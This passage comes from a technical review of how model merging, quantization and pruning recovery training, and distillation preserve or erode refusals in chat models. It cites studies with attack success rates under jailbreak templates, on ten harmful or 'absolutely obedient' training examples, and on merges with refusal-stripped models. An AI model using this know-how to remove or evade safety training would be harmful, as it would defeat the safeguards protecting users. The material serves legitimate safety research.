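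Each specialist wrote and answered questions in its own field, which gave 1,000 examples. For the safety data, a model without safety training wrote 1,000 harmful questions. The source models answered these, Llama Guard 2 picked out the refusals, and the researchers kept one refusal at random for each question. They dropped any question that no source model refused.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct and OpenBioLLM, a biomedical model:

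| Model or method | Data that guided the recipe | Safe answers | Biomedical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 alone | None | 97.9% | 68.9% |
| OpenBioLLM alone | None | 48.3% | 71.8% |
| TIES | Biomedical tests (grid search) | 89.3% | 74.1% |
| TIES | Synthetic biomedical data | 79.8% | 73.2% |
| TIES | Synthetic biomedical and safety data | 96.0% | 73.6% |
| SLERP | Biomedical tests (grid search) | 82.3% | 74.1% |
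| SLERP | Synthetic biomedical data | 86.0% | 74.2% |
| SLERP | Synthetic biomedical and safety data | 90.7% | 74.2% |

Every merge was better at biomedicine than either source but gave more unsafe answers than Llama 3. With TIES, adding the safety data to the search cut the share of unsafe answers from 20.2% to 4.0% without reducing accuracy. The source models and merging method were the same, so the improvement came from the data that guided the search.

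A merge can also be less safe than all its sources. Mistral 7B Instruct gave safe answers to 91.5% of the prompts and MAmmoTH2 to 64.8%, but a TIES merge of the two, guided only by science questions, gave safe answers to 61.6%. Adding a third model, WizardMath, which scored 80.0% by itself, lowered the figure to 49.1%. Safety data raised the two merges' scores to 78.1% and 76.6%, still well below Mistral's.

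The choice of ordinary data also affected safety. For the Llama pair, replacing the synthetic biomedical questions with real ones raised the share of safe answers from 79.8% to 89.7%, although neither set contained safety prompts. The increase seems to be a side effect, because neither search rewarded refusals. When the search included safety data, the source of the questions made little difference (96.0% with synthetic data and 96.2% with real data).

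The study has two weaknesses. Llama Guard 2 both selected the refusals for the search and judged the final answers, so any bias in the classifier helped the safety-aware merges. The safety test contained only harmful prompts and the biomedical tests were multiple-choice, so neither would have shown whether a merge had begun to refuse harmless requests.

### Why later results look better, and worse

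More recent experiments seem to contradict each other, with some merges keeping nearly all their refusals and others losing most of them. Much of this disagreement comes from which models the researchers merged, how large a share they gave each one, and how they tested the result.

*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that the source models matter most for safety. The study tested 120 merges, built from three chat models, two added skills, four merging methods and five coefficients. One skill was ordinary mathematics, and the other came from a public model whose maker had removed its refusals. Each merge received 400 harmful requests, and an answer counted as harmful only if two classifiers both labelled it harmful.

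Llama 3.1 8B complied with 17% of the requests before merging. Its merges with the mathematics skill complied with at most 8%, and its merges with the uncensored skill complied with up to 54%. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern. Mistral 7B complied with 48% before merging and with 51% to 65% after merging with either skill. The four merging methods gave results within 3.5 percentage points of each other.

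The apparent improvement from adding mathematics is mostly a scoring error. Ma and colleagues traced it largely to requests for copyrighted text, which the classifiers judged badly. A more cautious conclusion is that adding mathematics did no visible harm to the two well-aligned models. Hammoud and colleagues merged in specialist models that were unsafe, so their experiment is closer to adding the uncensored skill than to adding mathematics.

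Coefficients are harder to compare across studies, because equal coefficients don't mean equal influence. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to refuse jailbreak attempts and another to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm. They then merged the two with equal weights:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts refused | Harm level correct | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
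| Original Gemma 3 1B | 28.7% | 0.3% | 92.9% |
| Refusal copy | 88.0% | 0.8% | 73.8% |
| Classification copy | 0.8% | 77.0% | 100% |
| Linear merge | 81.1% | 12.7% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 81.2% | 12.9% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 82.2% | 0.6% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 85.3% | 0.8% | 72.9% |

The merged model retained refusal but not classification. The two task vectors barely conflicted in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, but the refusal vector was four to five times as large in every layer. The refusal copy had trained on about 262,000 examples and the classification copy on about 9,000. TIES and DARE-TIES favour large changes, so they made the imbalance worse.

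To check this explanation, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal copy on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The linear merge now refused 58.8% of jailbreak attempts. DARE-TIES, which had kept the most refusals, fell to 29.2%, about the level of the original Gemma, while its classification accuracy rose to 20.0%. This supports the idea that dataset size matters, though the retrained copy also refused less often before merging, at 77.0%. The classification scores may understate what the models know. Random guessing among four harm levels would give 25%, so most of the models probably failed to answer in the required format and might have kept some knowledge of the levels.

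These merges kept most of their refusals because the refusal copy made the largest changes. In an ordinary merge, a specialist with no safety training could just as easily make the largest changes, and the same mechanism would then reduce refusals.

Testing explains the rest. Ma and colleagues took merges that looked safe on plain requests and tried a set of six public jailbreak templates on them:

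| Chat model merged with the mathematics skill | Complied with plain requests | Complied under jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | At most 8% | 22–24% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | About 10% | 66–76% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 14% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 60% |

The merged Gemma model had the best result on plain requests and one of the worst under attack. But Gemma already complied with 64% of requests under the same attack templates before the merge, so the weakness came from the original chat model. Plain requests would not have revealed this weakness, and it would have looked like an effect of the merge if the tests had covered only the merged model.

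Merging can also make passages of a model's output degenerate even when its overall performance seems to improve, according to *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* (Qing, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026), which studied sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion weights. A refusal-phrase test would count some of this degenerate text as compliance.

### Merging to restore safety

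Merging can also repair a chat model that has lost some of its safety through LoRA fine-tuning. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) trains a second LoRA add-on on safety examples and blends it into the fine-tuned one, but only in layers where the fine-tuned one seems to have moved away from safe behaviour.

To find these layers, the method subtracts the pretrained weights from the chat model's weights. The result for each layer is a matrix V, which represents what alignment training changed. The method then projects the fine-tuning change ΔW onto this direction, with C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, and computes the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW. If the similarity falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the layer gets a weighted average of the two add-ons. Other layers keep the fine-tuned version.

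After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of the prompts in a harmful-request benchmark, up from 11.3%. SafeMERGE reduced this to 8.8%, and mathematics accuracy was 78.5%, practically the same as before the merge. For Qwen 2 7B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 18.2% to 25.3% after fine-tuning and fell to 8.2% after the merge. The best simple alternative was to mix 2,500 safety examples into the original fine-tuning data, which resulted in unsafe answers to 12.5% of prompts for Llama and 13.7% for Qwen.

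The safety add-on needed little data. Djuhera and colleagues tried 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples and kept the safest version. For both Qwen models, 500 examples gave a lower unsafe share on this benchmark than 2,500. However, they appear to have chosen the add-on and the threshold using the same benchmarks as for the final results, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new prompts. They also left over-refusal, a likely side effect of training only on safety examples, out of their main results.

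Merging can also combine different kinds of alignment training. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 merging methods with three ways of mixing training data to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Merging separately trained models generally worked better, and the paper's own method beat data mixing by 2% to 5%. However, noise from the individual models accumulated as more of them were merged. In both studies, at least one source model had been trained specifically for safety, which makes success much more likely than in a merge of whatever specialists are available.

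### Choosing a recipe

The first step is to test each source model separately, using the same harmful and harmless prompts that will later test the merge. Reading a model's description or inspecting its weights is not enough. Ma and colleagues developed a check that compares a task vector with the direction that removes refusals. It gave 0.99 for a model altered in exactly that way, but only 0.001 for one that had lost its refusals through ordinary training, even though that model complied with 63% of harmful requests. If a source model fails, the engineer can leave it out or repair it before merging. The merged model needs its own test even if every source model passes, partly because an attacker can prepare models that become unsafe only after a merge.

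Measuring the size of each task vector also helps, because a vector several times as large as the others will dominate the merge if the coefficients are equal. Choudhary and colleagues suggest scaling the vectors to the same size before merging, though they did not test this.

Task arithmetic or linear averaging is a sensible default merge method. Ma and colleagues found almost no difference between methods, and Djuhera and colleagues found linear merging more reliable than TIES, which worked in one of their settings and failed in several others. Simple methods also have fewer settings to tune. When Hammoud and colleagues merged Mistral models using a search guided only by science questions, 71.9% of answers were safe with SLERP and 61.6% with TIES. This may be because TIES gave the search more ways to raise accuracy while reducing refusals.

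The next choice is the data that will guide the recipe. It should include prompts from each specialist's field, harmful requests, and harmless requests that sound alarming. What to collect for the harmful requests depends on the method:

- A grid search needs only the prompts and a reliable way to judge the answers.
- A search like that of Hammoud and colleagues also needs refusals to serve as target answers, which the safest source model can write.
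- RegMean needs refusal dialogues as part of the safe model's sample text.
- For Expert Merging, the safe model could act as the specialist for harmful requests. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would need no written answers.

An engineer who adds safety data must also decide how much weight to give it. Hammoud and colleagues gave the biomedical data 0.3 times the weight of the safety data. Weighting them equally lowered the share of safe answers from 96.0% to 88.9% and did not improve biomedical accuracy. For a grid search, fixed limits are easier to justify than a weighted score. The engineer could discard every merge whose refusal rate is more than two points below that of the safest source model, or whose over-refusal rate is more than two points above that model's, and then pick the most accurate of the rest.

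Checking a limit that tight takes many prompts. With 200 harmful prompts and a true refusal rate of 95%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so chance alone could push a good merge over the limit. With 1,000 prompts, it is about 0.7 points. Searching through dozens of recipes also favours those that scored well on this set by chance, so the last few candidates should be tested on new prompts before one is chosen.

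The harmless prompts need to be chosen as carefully as the harmful ones. All four of the original merges by Choudhary and colleagues resisted jailbreaks far better than the unmodified Gemma. A search using only harmful prompts would have picked DARE-TIES, which refused 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the unmodified model.

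## Retraining a compressed model on a small dataset

Engineers use recovery training when choosing better calibration text can't prevent enough of the damage from compression. Recovery training can give a model behaviour that no earlier training produced, which a merge recipe can't do.

### How the training works

After pruning, the trainer runs examples through the smaller model and adjusts only the remaining weights. *RECAL* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. The pruned model first trains on answers that the unpruned model wrote. It then writes its own answers and trains to match the probabilities that the unpruned model assigns to each token in them.

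Removing about a quarter of Qwen3-8B with a structured form of Wanda cut its average accuracy on three years of a mathematics competition from 61.4% to 2.2%. Two stages of retraining raised accuracy to 36.8% and then 41.7%. A model in that state needs a lot of retraining, so the data used can change it substantially.

Quantization-aware training (QAT) repairs rounding errors in a similar way. The trainer keeps a full-precision copy of every weight but runs the model with rounded ones. For example, the earlier weight of 0.23 rounds to 0.2. If a larger value fits the training examples better, each update raises the full-precision copy slightly. Once the copy passes 0.25, the model runs with 0.3. Plain rounding would have given 0.2, so the difference comes entirely from the training examples.

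Some teams now quantize during reinforcement learning too. *QATFactory* (2026) reports an average of 50.8% on five mathematics tests with this approach, compared with 48.1% when quantization came after reinforcement learning and 52.1% without quantization. None of these experiments measured refusals.

### What the model learns to imitate

How dangerous a bad example is depends on the training target. Suppose the dataset contains a harmful request followed by an answer that begins with "Sure". The original model gives "Sure" a probability of 1% at that point, and the quantized model gives it 6%. The push on a token's score is its target probability minus its current probability:

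- Training on the dataset's text sets the target at 100%, so the push is 1 − 0.06 = +0.94, strongly towards complying.
- Training on the original model's probabilities sets the target at 1%, so the push is 0.01 − 0.06 = −0.05, slightly back towards refusing.

The same example therefore damages the model under one objective and repairs it under the other.

*Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) presents AQLM, a quantization method designed for 2 to 3 bits per weight. AQLM stores groups of weights as sums of vectors from learned tables. It adjusts those tables, along with scales and a few unquantized weights, until each block of layers gives nearly the same outputs as the original block. It uses ordinary web text for this but doesn't train the model to predict that text.

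*LLM-QAT* (Liu, Oğuz and colleagues, 2023) trains all the weights to match the original model's probabilities on about 100,000 texts. The original model generated these texts, starting each from a random token. *QLoRA* (Dettmers and Pagnoni, 2023), by contrast, is a fine-tuning method that freezes a 4-bit model and trains a small add-on with whatever dataset the user supplies.

The term "calibration data" can obscure these differences. Egiazarian and colleagues use it for their text, and so does *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), a distillation study that uses the data to train the weights of 4-bit models. A reader used to GPTQ could easily assume that the data only supplies measurements.

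The target also matters for capability. Xin and colleagues quantized a 7-billion-weight reasoning model to 4 bits and retrained it in several ways. These are its scores on the 2025 mathematics competition:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.5% |
| Quantized, no training | 58.7% |
| Trained on the text of its earlier fine-tuning data | 46.1% |
| Trained to match the original, same data | 62.0% |
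| Trained to match the original, programming data only | 62.0% |
| Trained to match the original, random tokens | 60.0% |

Training on the text did more damage than quantization had. The data came from a stage before the model's reinforcement learning, so training on it partly undid the effects of that later stage. Many chat models also get some of their safety training through reinforcement learning, so retraining them on earlier fine-tuning data could plausibly weaken refusals in the same way.

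The programming result is more encouraging, because mathematical ability recovered without mathematics in the data. Refusals might also recover without examples in the data, but Xin and colleagues did not test safety.

### Ten examples in Q-resafe

The most direct evidence about safety comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, who quantized Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B Instruct with AQLM, LLM-QAT, QLoRA and AWQ. They used three kinds of data, which they call calibration or "quantization-assisting" datasets:

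- Benign: ordinary conversations from a collection called UltraChat.
- Indirectly harmful: ten examples in the style of the "absolutely obedient agent" that Qi and colleagues invented, with no openly toxic content.
- Directly harmful: ten harmful instructions from AdvBench, with answers that comply.

Before quantization, the attack success rate was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma. These are the rates at 4 bits for the three methods that trained on the data:

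| Model | Method | Benign | Indirectly harmful | Directly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| Llama 2 | LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| Llama 2 | QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| Gemma | AQLM | 25.3% | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemma | LLM-QAT | 20.7% | 68.4% | 52.9% |
| Gemma | QLoRA | 39.4% | 68.6% | 61.3% |

Some figures in the paper's text don't match its table. For LLM-QAT on Llama with directly harmful data, for instance, the text gives 83.7%, while the table and appendix give 71.2%.

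Scores on two tests of general usefulness changed much less. With AQLM, Llama's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell from 6.65 to 6.40. An engineer who checked only that score would probably release the model.

### How much of the rise comes from quantization

The paper's title and abstract present these results as a risk of quantization, but most of the rise on harmful data seems to come from training. Chen and colleagues also list results for full-precision Llama after training on the same kinds of examples:

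| Version of Llama 2 | 10 directly harmful examples | 100 directly harmful examples | 10 indirectly harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 50.0% | 80.3% | 68.2% |
| AQLM, 8 bits | 75.3% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| AQLM, 4 bits | 77.4% | 81.9% | 75.5% |

With 100 examples, quantization adds almost nothing to the rates. For Gemma, the full-precision model ended up slightly worse than the 4-bit AQLM version, at 70.0% against 66.0%. The 8-bit results also suggest this, since rounding errors are tiny at 8 bits but the rates are nearly as high as at 4 bits.

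After retraining on ten directly harmful examples, there is a gap of 27 points between full precision and 4-bit AQLM. But the full-precision figures of 0.3% and 50.0% match those Qi and colleagues published for the same model in 2023. If Chen and colleagues reused those figures, part of the gap could come from a different set of test prompts or a different judge.

AQLM's own objective can't easily explain a rate of 77.4%, because it would only make the quantized blocks reproduce what the original model computes while reading harmful text. The appendix describes fine-tuning guided by instruction tuning, which suggests that the experiment trained the model on the written answers. So the result shows what happens when someone adds ordinary fine-tuning to AQLM, and it is weak evidence against AQLM's default procedure with web text.

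Chen and colleagues used the system prompt to tell the models in the indirectly harmful column to be absolutely obedient. They gave the other models a milder instruction, to always carry out the user's instructions, so the column doesn't show that indirect examples are more harmful than direct ones.

The benign results are the hardest to interpret. The main text describes the benign set as ten samples, but the appendix describes one pass through UltraChat, which would be far more data. There is no result for a full-precision model trained on the benign data. In a separate comparison, LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that needs no dataset, had an attack success rate of 19.2%, about the same as AQLM with benign data. Training on benign conversations may well have weakened refusals, as it did in the fine-tuning studies, but this experiment can't show how much.

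Bit width matters more below 4 bits. With benign data, AQLM's rate was 17.1% at 8 bits, 18.5% at 4, 28.6% at 3 and 40.1% at 2.

Chen and colleagues list AWQ as a method without a dataset, although it normally uses calibration text. They tested it with a decoding attack, which tries many sampling settings, such as a higher temperature, until one produces a harmful answer. The attack succeeded 42.4% of the time on the 4-bit model and 25.1% of the time on unquantized Llama at the same setting. Quantization therefore added about 17 points, and comparing 42.4% with the 0.3% from the ordinary test greatly exaggerates its effect. At other settings, the increase ranged from about 5 to 17 points.

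### The Q-resafe repair

Chen and colleagues also propose a repair, which gives the paper its name. It works as follows:

1. Give each prompt to both the full-precision model and the quantized one. Label the first model's answer as preferred and the second's as dispreferred.
2. Score each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, which estimates how much the answers depend on it. Mark the top 60% as safety-critical, and repeat the scoring every 1,000 steps.
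3. Train a LoRA add-on that changes only the marked weights, and round the changes to the quantized format.

The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and dispreferred answers, π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the quantized model before the repair, β sets the strength of the comparison, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the other one.

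For 4-bit Llama, the repaired models had attack success rates of 1.8% with benign data, 13.6% with indirectly harmful data and 13.5% with directly harmful data. For Gemma, the rates were 10.1%, 14.7% and 10.4%, close to its original 9.2%. The repair worked well, although Llama's rates with both kinds of harmful data stayed far above the 0.3% it started from.

Most of the safety improvement seems to come from the pairs of answers. On a 4-bit QLoRA model, ordinary fine-tuning with the repair dataset left the attack success rate at 26.9%, while plain DPO and Q-resafe, which both use the pairs, reached 2.4%. Selecting weights mainly saved time, cutting training from 3.8 to 1.2 GPU hours. The selection was also broad, at 60% of the weights, and when the researchers selected only the top 20%, the attack success rate was 13.9%.

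Repairing a compressed model also gives it new training. After repair with benign data, Llama scored 7.14 on MT-Bench, higher than the original model's 6.65. All the safety tests used harmful requests, so they could not detect whether the repaired models also refused harmless ones.

Wee and colleagues object that Q-resafe needs extra curated data and sacrifices some of the efficiency of quantization. The efficiency objection applies most clearly to the version for AWQ, which skips DPO and keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits. If it kept 60% of all weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, the average would be 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, nearly three times that of a 4-bit model.

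### Restoring refusals after pruning

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* tests the effect of recovery data more cleanly, because some of its runs differ only in the mix of examples. Removing two to seven layers from each of its four models, which had 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, caused the drop in refusals described in the section on pruning.

The researchers then prepared six pools of up to 1,000 examples each, covering structured output, function calling, instruction following, mathematics, safety and general requests. The safety pool mixed harmful requests with ordinary Alpaca instructions. The unpruned version of each model wrote all the answers, and the researchers trained the pruned version to predict them.

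A uniform mix split the tokens equally among the six pools. A second rule divided the tokens in proportion to the damage each ability had suffered. A planner ran 21 short trials and chose the mix it predicted would recover the most. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it gave the safety pool no tokens.

Here are the results for Qwen, tested on 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones that sound alarming. The approximate refusal rates follow from the study's combined safety scores, and the share of about 5% from its damage measurements:

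| Version | Share of tokens for safety | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | None | 97% | 51% |
| Planned mix, 1 million tokens | 0% | 50% | 6% |
| Damage-based mix, 1 million tokens | About 5% | About 68% | 9% |
| Uniform mix, 1 million tokens | 17% | About 99% | 59% |
| Uniform mix, 4.48 million tokens | 17% | About 98% | 52% |

All the Qwen recovery runs in this table trained the same parameters, LoRA add-ons in every remaining layer, so the data mix explains the difference between the runs with 1 million tokens. For Llama 3.2 1B, the planner also switched to training only the last three layers in full, so we can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of which weights were trained in the Llama runs.

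The planner left out safety data partly because the study's safety score averaged the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The unpruned Qwen scores (97 + 49) / 2 = 73, and the version with no safety data scores (50 + 94) / 2 = 72, even though it complies with half of the unsafe prompts. The uniform mix scores only about 70 because it refuses so many harmless prompts.

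The pruned model's high rate of over-refusal came from training on the answers of the original Qwen model, which already refused 51% of the harmless prompts. Over-refusal can also rise without such training data. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model whose refusal of harmful prompts reached 100% while its over-refusal rose from 2.8% to 15.6%.

These results come from one training recipe and very small models. The refusal test works by matching set phrases, but it agreed with a human reader on 92% of 240 sampled answers, and its errors are far too few to explain the gap between 50% and 99%.

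### Preparing recovery data

Before reviewing the dataset, an engineer should find out whether the tool trains any weights and what the training target is. If the model learns to predict the dataset's text, the data needs the same review as fine-tuning data, whatever the tool's documentation calls it. That review has to cover role-play and instructions about the model's identity, because a filter for toxic language would miss the indirectly harmful examples in Q-resafe.

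When the original model is available, training the compressed model to match its probabilities is the safer default. Xin and colleagues also got better results using the original 9-billion-weight model as the teacher than using a related 12-billion-weight model. When a tool can only train on text, the original model should write the answers. Old fine-tuning data is a poor substitute, especially if the original model later went through reinforcement learning.

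Some of the data should be about safety, and 10% of the tokens is a reasonable first trial, since the Qwen results suggest that 5% is too little and 17% is enough. In a run of 1 million tokens, that is 100,000 tokens, or about 670 dialogues of 150 tokens each. A model that lost its refusals through fine-tuning but still has all its layers may need far fewer dialogues. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with 50 safety examples, even after training on 5,000 benign ones. A pruned model probably needs more, because pruning removes part of the network.

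About half of the safety prompts should be harmless requests that sound alarming, because ordinary instructions like those from Alpaca don't teach the model to tell such requests from harmful ones. Someone should also read the original model's answers to these prompts and remove the mistaken refusals, or the compressed model will learn them. Replacing those refusals with helpful answers may improve the model, but it also trains the model to behave differently from the original. The engineer is then doing new safety training and can no longer describe the result as a restored copy.

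The training settings also need care. Xin and colleagues found that a learning rate 100 times too high lowered one 9-billion-weight model's mathematics score from 71.5% to 65.2%, even though the training matched the original model's probabilities. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* found that which weights were trained could matter more than the data mix, and that a trial with 300,000 tokens was enough to pick the better option.

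Saving a copy of the compressed model before recovery training also helps, as does training a full-precision copy on the same data. If refusals fall in the full-precision copy too, the data or the training settings are the cause, and using more bits won't fix the problem.

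## Choosing prompts and answers for distillation

Recovery training repairs a model that used to behave well. In distillation, the student is usually a smaller model with a different training history, and it may never have learned to refuse anything.

### Written answers and token probabilities

The simpler form of distillation trains the student on answers that the teacher wrote. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer y, the student minimizes

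−Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

where q is the student's probability for each token. This is ordinary fine-tuning on a machine-written dataset. It works with any teacher whose text the developer can get, including a commercial model that keeps its probabilities private.

The other form matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. At each position, the student minimizes the KL divergence

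KL(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p is the teacher's probability and v runs over the vocabulary. The developer needs access to those probabilities, and the two models normally need the same vocabulary.

Suppose that after a borderline request the teacher starts with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time, while the student's probabilities are 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) = 0.38, and training reduces it by moving the student towards the teacher's probabilities. If the developer instead collects only one written answer, what the student learns about the request depends on chance, because there is a 40% probability that the answer starts with "Sure" and teaches the student to comply. With many answers per prompt, the two forms of distillation have the same target on average.

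### Letting the student write

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer to each prompt and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for every position in that answer, so the student trains on its own mistakes. The second stage of RECAL, the repair for pruned models, works this way. If a teacher refuses from the first word, the answers it writes never show how to recover after a reply has begun with "Sure, here is". On-policy training covers that case if the teacher would switch to refusing at that point.

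On-policy methods often use the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σᵥ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]. It weights each token by the student's probability, q(v), so the penalty is largest for tokens that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher. A student too small to match the teacher's full distribution therefore tends to concentrate on one of the teacher's common types of response, such as a plain refusal.

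### What the developer has to choose

A distillation dataset involves at least six choices:

- The prompts determine which situations the student sees. If they are all mathematics problems, there will be no refusals to learn from.
- The prompt template is the text and special tokens around each prompt. It can match the format of the finished product or differ from it.
- The teacher supplies its errors, and sometimes other traits, along with its skills. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation passed on wrong behaviour disproportionately, and more so as the student relied more on the teacher.
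- Filters remove answers that look wrong, short or unsafe.
- The languages in the dataset may not match those of the student's users.
- Refusals can stay in the dataset or go. A developer who wants a better programming assistant may delete them as failed answers.

Filtering a reasoning model's data by the final answer alone can miss problems. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a student trained on safe answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 still complied with many harmful requests. The researchers found five risky patterns in the reasoning before those answers. Removing all five cut the attack success rate from 45.0% to 21.0%, but removing only four and keeping the examples that wavered slightly brought no improvement.

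### How the prompt template changes the result

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three student chat models, each from a larger teacher in its own family, on Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. Half of the loss measured how poorly the student predicted Dolly's answers, and the other half was the KL divergence between the student's predictions and the teacher's.

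The researchers formatted the same 11,435 examples either with the model's chat template or as plain text with simple headings. They then tested every student in chat format on two benchmarks of harmful requests. These are the attack success rates:

| Student | Benchmark | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
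| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The chat template was worse in every row, by 3.5 to 32 points. The 29.8% for Llama looks like an outlier, because the same plain-text data gave 12.6% with the reverse divergence.

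Students that trained on plain text also learned less. Their scores for overlap with reference answers rose by 1 to 5 points, compared with 6 to 9 for students that trained with the chat template. Mixing the formats didn't avoid the trade-off. With half the examples in each format, Gemma got nearly all the gain in usefulness, but its SORRY-Bench rate still reached 38.9%.

Budathoki and colleagues name the student's template as the main cause, but their results suggest that the teacher's template matters too. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 18.3% when only the student used the chat template, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. Fine-tuning may also have removed some of the teachers' refusals. An appendix describes the teachers as fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B in chat format raised its own rate from 12.1% to 46.4%.

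Much of the damage also appeared without a teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data in chat format gave SORRY-Bench rates of 53.2% for the Gemma student and 41.7% for Qwen, about the same as distillation.

The researchers suggest training on plain text and deploying in chat format, but this protects the student mainly in chat format. When they also tested in plain text, Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate rose from 19.9% before distillation to 41.0% after plain-text distillation, and Qwen's rose from 44.9% to 57.7%. Anyone who downloads an open model can send it plain text, so this approach suits a hosted product better than an open release.

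All the students were trained with LoRA on general instructions, without safety examples. The size of the effect could be quite different if all the weights were trained or if the data were mathematics or code.

### Safe answers that made students less safe

Including a careful teacher's refusals in the distillation data doesn't guarantee a safer student. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to teach three chat models to refuse harmful requests in many languages. They sent 28,190 prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained the three models on its written answers.

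They tested the students on 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages, six of which were absent from the training data. GPT-4o judged the answers. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the prompts, and the students did as follows:

| Student | Unsafe before | Unsafe after training on all answers | Unsafe after training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
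| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen held up over five runs each. Llama's did not, since three of its four runs ended below 12.5%, although those runs produced more incoherent or off-topic answers. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of a LoRA add-on gave 19.8%, so LoRA isn't the cause. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion weights, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

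The researchers offer three explanations. One is that many of the teacher's answers were "boundary" cases, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. For example, when asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini wrote a short, balanced essay. Another model classified 57.2% of the teacher's answers as simple refusals, 33.1% as boundary cases and 9.7% as neither. The last column of the table shows the results of training on the simple refusals alone.

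This explanation has the best support, but the experiment also removed the 9.7% that were neither, including answers that complied with harmful requests, and shrank the dataset by more than 40%. The researchers didn't measure over-refusal.

The study's second explanation is that distillation amplifies the teacher's weaknesses. That would fit the general finding about teacher errors, but no experiment in the study tests it directly. In one published example, the distilled Llama gave practical advice in reply to a Korean question about a biological attack. The teacher had refused that question, so this failure wasn't a copy of the teacher's answer.

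The researchers consider the third explanation, catastrophic forgetting, the most important. It occurs when training on a narrow task erases abilities the model already had. School mathematics scores fell by about 8 points for Llama and Gemma and 5 for Qwen. However, Gemma became much less safe, while Llama, with a similar drop in mathematics, did not. Training on simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally, yet their mathematics scores stayed low. Forgetting may well contribute, but a general loss of ability doesn't predict the loss of safety.

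A student model's skill in each language also affects how safe it appears. Before distillation, Qwen often failed to give a sensible answer in Swahili, which was not in the training data. After distillation, its share of invalid answers in Swahili and Javanese fell by about ten percentage points, while its share of unsafe answers rose. The original model had seemed safer than it was because it understood too little to give harmful answers.

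### Learning from a teacher that refuses everything

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, made chat models safer using a teacher that would be useless as a product. Their method has three steps:

1. Calculate the model's refusal direction from 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts, and add it to the activations of a copy of the model. This copy is the teacher, and it refuses almost everything.
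2. Let the teacher refuse the harmless prompts. Compare its token probabilities with the original model's and pick the 50 tokens that the added direction promotes most often, such as "Sorry" and "illegal".
3. Give the student, which starts as the original model, 100 harmful prompts and let it write eight answers to each. Minimize the reverse KL divergence from the teacher, counting only the 50 chosen tokens.

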